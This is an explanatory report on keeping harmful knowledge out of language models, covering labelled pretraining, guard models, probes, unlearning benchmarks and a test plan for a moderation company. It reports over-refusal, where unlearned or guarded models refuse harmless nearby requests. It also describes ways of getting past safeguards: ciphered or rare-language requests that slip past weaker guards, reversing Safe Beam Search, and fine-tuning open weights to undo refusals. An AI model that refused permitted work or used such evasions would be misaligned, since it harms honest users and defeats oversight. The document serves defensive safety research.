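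The ordering probably explains HySAC's lead. When the researchers dropped the penalty that places unsafe captions beyond safe images, the 30.5% in the second row fell to 1.4%. Extra data doesn't explain the lead, because Safe-CLIP was trained on the same sets of four.

Matching an unsafe image with the caption that describes it is close to what a moderator does. Safe-CLIP lost about half of CLIP's ability to do this, while HySAC does it better than CLIP. But whoever runs HySAC chooses whether to move a query toward safe or unsafe content, so it would also be a better search tool than the original CLIP for someone looking for unsafe images.

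Poppi and colleagues also searched collections of real unsafe images mixed with safe ones. HySAC returned safe results more often than Safe-CLIP in five of six comparisons. The exception was a search for pictures in a collection that includes violence and discrimination, where 80.1% of HySAC's results were safe, compared with 83.4% of Safe-CLIP's. The researchers had no matching safe alternatives for the unsafe images, so they couldn't check whether the results were relevant. This makes the test easier than the first, because a system that returned a random safe picture every time would score 100%.

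HySAC only finds existing pictures and captions. A language model writes new text, so its developer needs to mark harmful material in a way that also affects what the model writes.

### Labels in the training text

Developers can leave harmful text in the training data and label it. Korbak and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Their software scored each sentence or line of the training documents and put a "good" marker in front if the score reached a threshold, or a "bad" marker if it didn't. The model learns which text is likely to follow each marker, and the developer then starts its output with the good one. In the toxicity experiments, the researchers also stopped the model from writing either marker. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models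 with about 100 million weights.

Maini and colleagues took the idea further in models with 1.7 billion weights. Two classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score to miss less unsafe text. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages only, adding up to 5% of the passage's length.

Because the tag could appear anywhere in an unsafe passage, a model that had learned its placement perfectly would satisfy roughly

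p(tag comes next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(unsafe | text so far).

The probability of the tag is therefore a running estimate of whether the text is harmful. Safe Beam Search uses this estimate while the model writes:

1. Keep several partial answers and extend each with its most likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, look up the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
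4. From the rest, keep the answers that the model finds most likely, and repeat.

This compares answers only with each other, so the search keeps half the candidates even when all of them are harmful, and needlessly discards half when all of them are harmless.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite mildly unsafe text (scores 1 to 3) with context and warnings. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned the worst text (scores 4 and 5) into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned those conversations into educational articles, which they call moral education.

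They then trained all the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which brought the attack success rate close to zero for every model. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. The table shows the results as changes are added one at a time.

| Training data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
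| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think this is because it wasn't trained on unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. That fits the blind-spot argument, but the difference is only five percentage points. The safest text may also differ from the rest in subject and style.

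Introducing the tag earlier also seems to help. A model trained with the tag only during fine-tuning had an attack success rate of about 30%, compared with about 8% for the one trained with it throughout pretraining. But the first model had ordinary pretraining, while the second apparently also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which had already lowered the rate to 20% without any tags. Nearly half of the gap may therefore come from those changes to the data rather than from the timing of the tag.

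It's also unclear whether the method causes over-refusal. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from it, but the test on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful showed no such loss.

None of these tests measured how accurately the tag's probability separates harmful from harmless text. This would be easy to measure, and the moderation company could try using the probability as a score for each post.

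Labelled training doesn't prevent a model from learning to produce harmful text, which makes it weaker than loss masking in this respect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) object in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that a model trained with such labels still acquires harmful knowledge, which a jailbreak might bring out. The protection also depends on how someone runs the model, as it does when steering a model trained on toxic text. A person with the weights could leave out Safe Beam Search, or reverse it and keep the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.

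### Moving the knowledge into a guard model

Recognition and production can also go into separate models. A guard model scores each request. If the score is low enough, the main model answers. The guard can check the answer too, even while the main model is still writing it. If a score is too high, the software blocks the exchange or sends it elsewhere.

In the purest version, only the guard has the harmful knowledge. The developer filters the main model's training data and trains the guard on labelled examples of what the filter removed. A guard that outputs a single number can't write a hateful post or a dangerous procedure, however someone phrases the request. Someone could still use its scores to choose among another model's outputs, so the developer should reveal only whether the guard blocked a request, and limit how often anyone can submit requests.

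A classifier that guards a model can also draw on expertise that would be hard to put into a general training set. Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear subjects with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, ran them through the classifier and shared the results. The agency's experts checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, which let them correct the classifier's judgements without sharing everything they knew. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

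The moderation company could rely mostly on the guard. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that labels content according to a policy the user supplies, so the company could change its rules without retraining the model. But the model reasons in words before it gives a label, so it can't serve as a guard that outputs only a number. It is also built on gpt-oss, and OpenAI filtered that model's training data to remove hazardous biology, so the guard may have inherited gaps in its knowledge. This shouldn't matter much for hate speech, but it would be worth testing the guard on dangerous biology before using it there.

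Separating the two models also creates a problem for moderators who ask the main model for help, because a guard that reacts to the subject of their question may block it before it reaches the main model. The moderator may then get only the guard's label. A moderator can remove a post based on a score without an explanation, but can't use that score to tell the author which rule the post broke.

### Reading the main model's own activations

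A developer can fit a linear probe to the main model's activations and use it as the guard instead of running a second model. A probe on 4,096 activations needs only 4,096 multiplications per token, while a separate guard model with a billion weights needs about a billion. A probe also has access to what the main model has already computed about the text, such as the meaning of a request written in code.

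A probe can detect only what the main model's activations represent, so the main model must keep enough knowledge of harmful content for the probe to recognise it. For example, probes on Rathi and Radford's smallest token-filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. A separate guard model doesn't have this limitation, because its developer can train it on unfiltered text.

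HySAC comes with a similar classifier, which labels an image unsafe if its embedding lies beyond a certain distance from the centre. Safe-CLIP's embeddings show no comparable separation by distance, though a probe might find a difference along some other direction.

On a set of 442 mixed images, HySAC's classifier missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones, the lowest rate of the six classifiers that Poppi and colleagues compared. It wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones, the highest rate. The reported accuracy of 78.9% is inconsistent with those error rates, which imply an accuracy of at least 83.5% for any mix of safe and unsafe images. On another set HySAC scored 99.5%, but all of those images appear to have been unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

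A probe may fail when the model it guards fails. If a jailbreak suppresses the internal signal of harmfulness along with the refusal, as *HARC* describes, a probe that relies on that signal will miss the request. With a separate guard, an attacker has to fool two different models. A probe also needs refitting whenever further training changes the activations. A company that can afford both could run the probe on every request and pass doubtful cases to a separate guard.

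### When the guard is weaker than the model

Guards have to check every exchange, so developers usually make them much smaller than the models they protect. A small guard may let an attacker's request through because it can't work out the meaning, even though the main model can. The request might be written in a rare language or a home-made cipher, or refer to a pathogen only through an obscure paper about it. The number of such requests grows as main models improve, unless guards improve too.

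One answer to this objection is that judging a text often takes much less ability than writing it. Chen and colleagues compared ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small fine-tuned classifier had an F1 score of 0.94, and a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model, scored 0.96. When the researchers used the large model to double-check the small one's decisions on real training data, the filter stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed from the test documents, and that labelled examples convey what counts as harmful better than a written description does.

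This shows that a small guard can do well on plain text, but the objection is mainly about disguised text, and nobody had tried to disguise the test documents. They were a model's answers to WMDP questions (harmful) and to ordinary science questions (harmless).

Checking the main model's answers helps catch some disguised requests, because the attacker needs an answer they can use. If the request is in cipher but the answer is in plain English, a guard can still read the answer. An attacker may ask for the answer in cipher too, but the guard could then flag unreadable text as suspicious.

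Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the June 2026 announcement of two versions of a model, gives some evidence of how well guards withstand deliberate attacks. Fable 5 has guards that Anthropic describes as separate AI systems. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. An outside partner tried harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. It keeps records of all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread a harmful task over many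 requests, which a guard that reads one exchange at a time would miss. These tests focused on hacking, so they are weaker evidence about biology.

A developer can also compensate for a weak guard by blocking more. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Even a modest guard can reliably detect that a question is about biology, but a block this broad also stops a lot of legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

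Fable 5.1 had stronger hacking abilities than Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for that reason. The company expected the guards to keep blocking some harmless uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch. A wider margin is therefore a practical answer to the objection, but it blocks some harmless requests from honest users, and may block more as the gap between guard and model widens.

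When a harmless request is flagged by mistake, sending it to a weaker model inconveniences the user less than refusing it would. This works only if the weaker model can't do much harm itself, and the models available for this role become more capable with each generation. By November, biology requests flagged in Fable 5.2 went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

### What laboratories do

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents from 2025 and 2026 describe filtering and guards in different combinations.

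| Models | Weights | Filtering described | Main protection described |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Published | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | Refusal training |
| Fable 5 and later versions (Anthropic, 2026) | Private | Subjects not named | Guards that pass requests to weaker models |
| Mythos 5 and later versions (Anthropic, 2026) | Private | Same model as Fable | Looser guards, for vetted users |

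OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so it evidently sees some use for filtering in private models too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. This is blunter than removing dangerous documents, because it also reduces the amount of harmless biology in the training data.

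At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues tested a filter for the same four subjects by pretraining pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin above guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a filter would remove from a far more capable model. They left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

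It isn't clear whether Anthropic uses such a filter in its products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions data filtering "including deduplication and classification" without naming a subject. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the latest system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful change in its account of training. Neither company's description of its training data singles out toxic language.

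Whatever Anthropic filtered, a lot of dangerous knowledge remains. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 is the same model and has the same knowledge, which the guards have to prevent people from using.

Anthropic continued this approach in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that most applications automatically pass flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but developers who connect to the model directly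 must set this up themselves.

If Anthropic had removed the knowledge, it would have had nothing extra to offer the verified users. In June, it reported that Mythos 5 had helped its own protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Filtering out enough biology to stop a weapons maker might have removed some of that ability, and Anthropic could not have restored it for a vaccine researcher by changing settings later. Guards let the company decide what each user can access, but it has to trust its vetting, because a verified researcher can still misuse what the model provides.

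### Why publishing the weights changes the choice

Guards and verification programmes work only when people have to go through them to reach the model. OpenAI says of gpt-oss that once the weights are public, a determined attacker can fine-tune the model to get around refusals, and the company can't add new protections or withdraw access. It tells businesses that use the model that they may need to build their own safeguards to match those around its private models, but an attacker running a copy of the model won't add them.

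Leaving out the harmful knowledge is the only protection that reliably stays with a model once its weights are published. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can withstand far more hostile fine-tuning than models with safeguards added afterwards. So it makes sense for a developer to accept the drawbacks of filtering in an open model, even if it would prefer guards in a private one. The developer can still publish a guard alongside the open model for those who want it.

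OpenAI also tested what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, for biology and hacking. Even with the company's own training tools, the model didn't reach the level that OpenAI classes as high capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version without special training. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little to what attackers could already get. That conclusion applies only to this model at that time, and a more capable one could fail the same test. The test also doesn't show how much the filter helped, because measuring that would require comparing the model with an unfiltered copy.

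Private weights can become public too, if someone steals or leaks them. The developer then loses every protection that depended on its servers, and losing a model with all its dangerous knowledge intact is worse than losing a filtered one. Safeguards on a model's use therefore depend on keeping its weights secure.

Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology guards two months after launch, but a developer has to filter the data before pretraining begins. A company that keeps its weights private now but may publish them later would need to filter from the start, train a second model, or confine the dangerous knowledge to weights it can delete before release.

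## Testing recognition and production separately

A developer has to check both that the model has lost the ability to produce harmful material and that it can still recognise it. Most studies of unlearning report only accuracy on questions about the forgotten subject, which should fall, and accuracy on general knowledge, which should not. For dangerous knowledge, these scores usually come from WMDP and MMLU respectively. Studies of toxic language, such as *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), report how toxic the model's output is and use perplexity and MMLU to check its other abilities.

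### What the usual pair of scores misses

A multiple-choice test can fail to show that an unlearned model no longer writes coherent text, because the test only compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes tests on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. One of them, made with NPO, wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. Its scores were still respectable for an unlearned model, at 26.8% on dangerous biology, which is close to guessing, and 54.6% on MMLU.

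Tests of general knowledge are also too broad to reveal damage to knowledge close to the forgotten subject. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including virology. If a model's accuracy fell from 65% to 25% in virology and stayed the same in the other 56, its average across subjects would fall by only 0.7 points.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue in *BLUR* that the forget and retain questions in common benchmarks are so different that they give a false picture of success. They give the example of a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, which doesn't clearly belong in either set because Botox is an ordinary medicine but also botulinum toxin, a potential weapon. Their benchmark (unrelated to the RMU variant of the same name) combines a forget question and a retain question in one prompt. Unlearned models gave much less of the retained information in response to these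 prompts than to the retain question alone. A moderator who pastes in a long thread with one dangerous message could have the same problem.

Some knowledge belongs in both sets. If a developer unlearns a newspaper article about an earthquake, the model should still know about the earthquake from other sources. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose final version appeared in July 2026, tests this with 120 invented professors described in five documents. Sixty appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more who appear in no other. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on all five documents, then tested nine unlearning methods for removing one of them. They compared the resulting models with one trained only on the other four.

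The table shows three of the nine methods. The first three columns of scores measure overlap with the right answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last is the average score on six standard benchmarks.

| Model | Only in the forgotten document | In all documents | Only in other documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained without the forgotten one | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
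| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

All nine methods lowered the score for shared knowledge, to between 33.5 and 74.0, but none lowered general ability by more than five points. Some of this damage comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers kept training until the score for knowledge found only in the other documents dropped below 70. Stopping earlier would have spared more shared knowledge, but even with this much training, the models kept far too much of the document they were meant to forget.

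For the moderation company, shared knowledge would include the meanings of slurs and the stereotypes behind them. Both appear in the hateful posts the company wants a model to forget, and in news reports and history books.

### ConceptGuard and contextual separation

*ConceptGuard*, released in August 2026, contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless uses of the same concept, covering 68 dual-use concepts. The harmful examples come from a public collection of dangerous requests with answers by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each request with a concept that also has good uses, and wrote a harmless question and answer about that concept. Two annotators merged narrow concepts into broader ones and checked samples of GPT-5's work. One pair matches a request for a script that steals user data with a question about how to protect such data. The largest concepts are cybersecurity, with 302 pairs, and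 social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access, for example by phishing), with 219.

The test has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on both halves, so that it learns to give the harmful answers as well as the harmless ones.
2. Apply an unlearning method, with the harmful half as the forget set and the harmless half as the retain set.
3. Ask the model harmful and harmless questions. GPT-5.4 rates the harmfulness of its answers to the harmful questions and the helpfulness of its answers to the harmless ones, both from 0 to 1.
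4. For each concept c, calculate the contextual separation,

separation(c) = helpfulness(c) − harmfulness(c),

and average it over all concepts, weighted by their number of questions.

A perfect model would score 1. A model that helps with everything, or with nothing, would score about 0.

The researchers tested gradient ascent, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and UNDIAL, which makes the harmful tokens less likely in a model's own earlier predictions and then trains the model on the result. They used Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 2.5 models with about 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. The table gives the results for Llama.

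| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

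RMU did best of the four unlearning methods, with a separation of 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31. The model that never saw the harmful half during fine-tuning scored 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62, twice RMU's separation. About half of the gap comes from RMU's lower helpfulness and half from its greater harmfulness.

Gradient ascent lowered harmfulness to its original level but left the model less helpful than before any fine-tuning. It did even worse on the smallest Qwen model, with a separation of 0.08 − 0.07 = 0.01. GPT-5.4 was instructed to give incomprehensible answers a low harmfulness score, so a developer looking only at harmfulness might choose a broken model as the safest.

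Subtracting one score from the other can also mislead, so it's safer to look at both. RMU has a better separation than the original model, even though its answers are more harmful (0.21 compared with 0.08), because fine-tuning had made the model more helpful. The original Llama's helpfulness score is strangely low, since it should be able to explain how to protect data. GPT-5.4 may have given higher scores to the kind of answer that the fine-tuning taught.

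The model trained to refuse was fine-tuned on the harmless half and on harmful requests paired with short refusals. Its separation of 0.43 was higher than that of every unlearning method, though it was a little less helpful than RMU, which suggests some over-refusal. But it had been trained to refuse requests much like those in the test. Nobody tested whether this model, or the one fine-tuned only on the harmless half, had lost the ability to produce harmful answers. The second model probably learned about fraud and hacking in pretraining, so its low harmfulness may reflect the original model's refusals and not a lack of knowledge.

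RMU did better on larger models, with separation rising from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 across the three Qwen models. SimNPO scored 0.41 on each of the two larger ones.

How well a model separated a concept depended more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method. In Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the top three under all four methods, and automation was always in the bottom three. In the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were always in the top three, and automation joined them under three of the four methods. A developer therefore can't rely on a method's average score, or on its results with another model. The rankings of individual concepts are uncertain, though, because each concept has only 38 pairs on average. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its results are averages of three runs or come from single runs.

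*ConceptGuard* leaves out inherently malicious subjects, such as bioterrorism, so its results apply more to fraud and disinformation than to weapons. Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write differently, a model might learn to separate the two halves partly by style. The test questions come from the same answers the models trained on, so the scores partly measure memory. *ConceptGuard* leaves jailbreaks and relearning to other benchmarks.

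For a moderation company, the benchmark's most important limit is that it tests harmless use, not moderation. The models never had to say what was wrong with a harmful text. A request to steal data is worded differently from a question about protecting it, so a model might handle both correctly and still fail to tell a fake bank notice from a real one.

### Refusing questions about nearby subjects

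Unlearning can also make a model refuse questions just outside the forgotten subject. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model that unlearns the Harry Potter books and then refuses questions about *Fantastic Beasts*, which is set in the same fictional world. Zhong, Liu and Zhu tested for this with multiple-choice questions about neighbouring subjects. The options included refusals such as "I do not know", so a needless refusal counted as a wrong answer.

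| Harry Potter test | Neighbouring subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| Original model with instructions on what to refuse | 26.8% | 60.3% |
| NGDiff | 37.7% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals and good answers | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| New method | 58.5% | 59.2% |

NGDiff, which balances the updates for forgetting and for retention, left the MMLU score unchanged but cut the model's accuracy on neighbouring subjects by about a third. Instructions in the prompt reduced that accuracy even more, again with almost no effect on MMLU.

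The new method avoided this loss, partly because its training included questions about neighbouring subjects. It did less well on computer security, where accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 96.3% to 88.8%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were refusals rather than wrong answers. A developer would want to know, because refusals might need only better refusal training, while wrong answers could mean the model has lost knowledge it needs.

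### The missing test of moderation

No published study seems to have measured how accurately a language model labels a kind of harmful material before and after unlearning that material. Atil and colleagues measured only toxic output and general knowledge after unlearning toxicity. Dang, Hoang and colleagues tested a model on statements about minority groups before and after unlearning, but the model had unlearned biology and computer security.

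The closest evidence comes from Poppi and colleagues, who tested how well models find the right caption for an unsafe image. When the search could return both safe and unsafe captions, Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content, was about half as good as CLIP. When it could return only unsafe captions, CLIP found the right one 72.8% of the time and Safe-CLIP 56.0%. Safe-CLIP was therefore worse at telling unsafe captions apart, and it also tended to choose safe captions for unsafe images. Both would be serious faults in a moderator, but these scores measure how well a model matches images to captions, not how well it judges posts.

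*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) measures accuracy at labelling toxic comments. The researchers used RoBERTa, a small model, only to classify text. They trained it on data that wrongly labelled toxic comments about LGBTQ groups as normal, then used unlearning to undo the effect of those labels. With their method, accuracy was 88.88% on closely related comments and 92.73% on the rest. Another method corrected most of the wrong labels but substantially reduced accuracy on the related comments. This shows that unlearning can correct a moderation model's mistakes, but the researchers weren't trying to remove an ability to write toxic text.

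The missing experiment would take little work for anyone who already has an unlearned model. They would give the same labelled posts to the model before and after unlearning and compare its answers.

### A test plan

The moderation company should run the whole test plan separately for toxic language and dangerous knowledge, because good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the other.

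| Ability | Measure | Compare with | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify harmful text | Accuracy on harmful and harmless posts, as two figures | The model before unlearning | More missed harm, more false alarms or no usable label |
| Distinguish kinds of harm | Accuracy for each category, then the average | The model before unlearning | Different harms get the same label |
| Refuse coherently | Share of harmful requests that get a clear, truthful refusal | The model before unlearning, and one with refusal training only | Nonsense, made-up answers or fewer refusals |
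| Answer benign neighbours | Helpfulness and refusal rate on harmless questions about the same and nearby subjects | The model before unlearning | A much larger loss than on general knowledge |
| Fail to produce | Share of harmful requests that get a usable harmful answer, with and without jailbreaks | A model with refusal training only | Jailbreaks work as well as on the comparison model |
| Resist relearning | Amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the ability | A model trained on filtered data | The ability returns much sooner, or after unrelated training |

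A model can be useless at classifying harmful text and still have high overall accuracy. If 2% of posts are hateful, a model that labels every post harmless is 98% accurate. Averaging its accuracy on hateful posts (0%) and harmless posts (100%) instead gives 50%, the same as guessing. The test should include sarcasm, quoted slurs and harmless posts about minority groups, where earlier filters made many of their mistakes.

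Both versions of the model should label the same posts, because this makes small changes easier to detect. If b posts go from right to wrong after unlearning and c go from wrong to right, then

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

shows how far the change exceeds what chance would produce, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by only three points, but z is 3.6, so the loss is almost certainly real.

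The company should also fit a linear probe to the model's activations before and after unlearning. If the probe still works but the model's written labels are wrong, the company could use the probe as its classifier. If both fail, the model has probably lost its internal signal of harm.

High probe scores can be misleading, however. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that probes detected politically sensitive questions perfectly in four language models, but could also tell food from technology perfectly. With 4,096 activations and only a few hundred examples, a probe can usually find a direction that separates any two groups of texts it was fitted to. Frank recommends testing a probe on categories it wasn't fitted to. For instance, the company could fit a probe to racist and harmless posts, then test it on posts that attack disabled people.

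Another test is whether the model can distinguish kinds of harm. Methods such as RMU, which push all dangerous text towards the same activations, could pass the first test and fail this one. For dangerous knowledge, the hardest examples should be pairs from the same field, such as a passage on making a vaccine and one on making a virus more contagious. For toxic language, they might be a threat and an insult aimed at the same person.

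To check that the model refuses coherently, a person or another model has to read its answers, because a search for stock refusal phrases misses nonsense and made-up facts. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, the original Llama refused 98% of harmful prompts, while a version unlearned with a method called IDK-AP refused none. The change didn't show up in that version's multiple-choice scores. The company should also give the model harmful posts to label, to check that it doesn't refuse.

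*ConceptGuard*'s pairs are a good template for testing whether the model still answers harmless questions close to the subjects it unlearned. The company should write its own pairs about those subjects and keep them out of the training data. It should add questions like the one about Botox, which belong to neither side, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The test of production compares the unlearned model with one that has had only refusal training, because a low rate of harmful answers to plain requests doesn't show that unlearning has added anything. The difference should appear when testers use jailbreaks or write the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Testers should score coherence separately, so that they don't count a model as safe when it only produces incoherent text.

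One try per request isn't enough to test whether a model produces toxic language. A model that writes something hateful 1% of the time has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of doing so at least once in 25 tries. Even if none of n independent tries produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 tries.

**Resisting relearning.** Hu and colleagues provide fine-tuning text for this test at three levels of relatedness to the forgotten subject. For WMDP, the levels are closely related text that doesn't contain the answers, text on college biology, and meaningless placeholder text. If fine-tuning on the placeholder text brings the ability back, the unlearning had only masked it.

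Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate the recovery of knowledge as well as its loss. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined explanations for answers that had changed after attempts to restore the knowledge in two of the models. Only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the correct answer. Testers should therefore ask for written answers after fine-tuning too. This test matters most for developers who plan to publish the weights, and they should run it before release.
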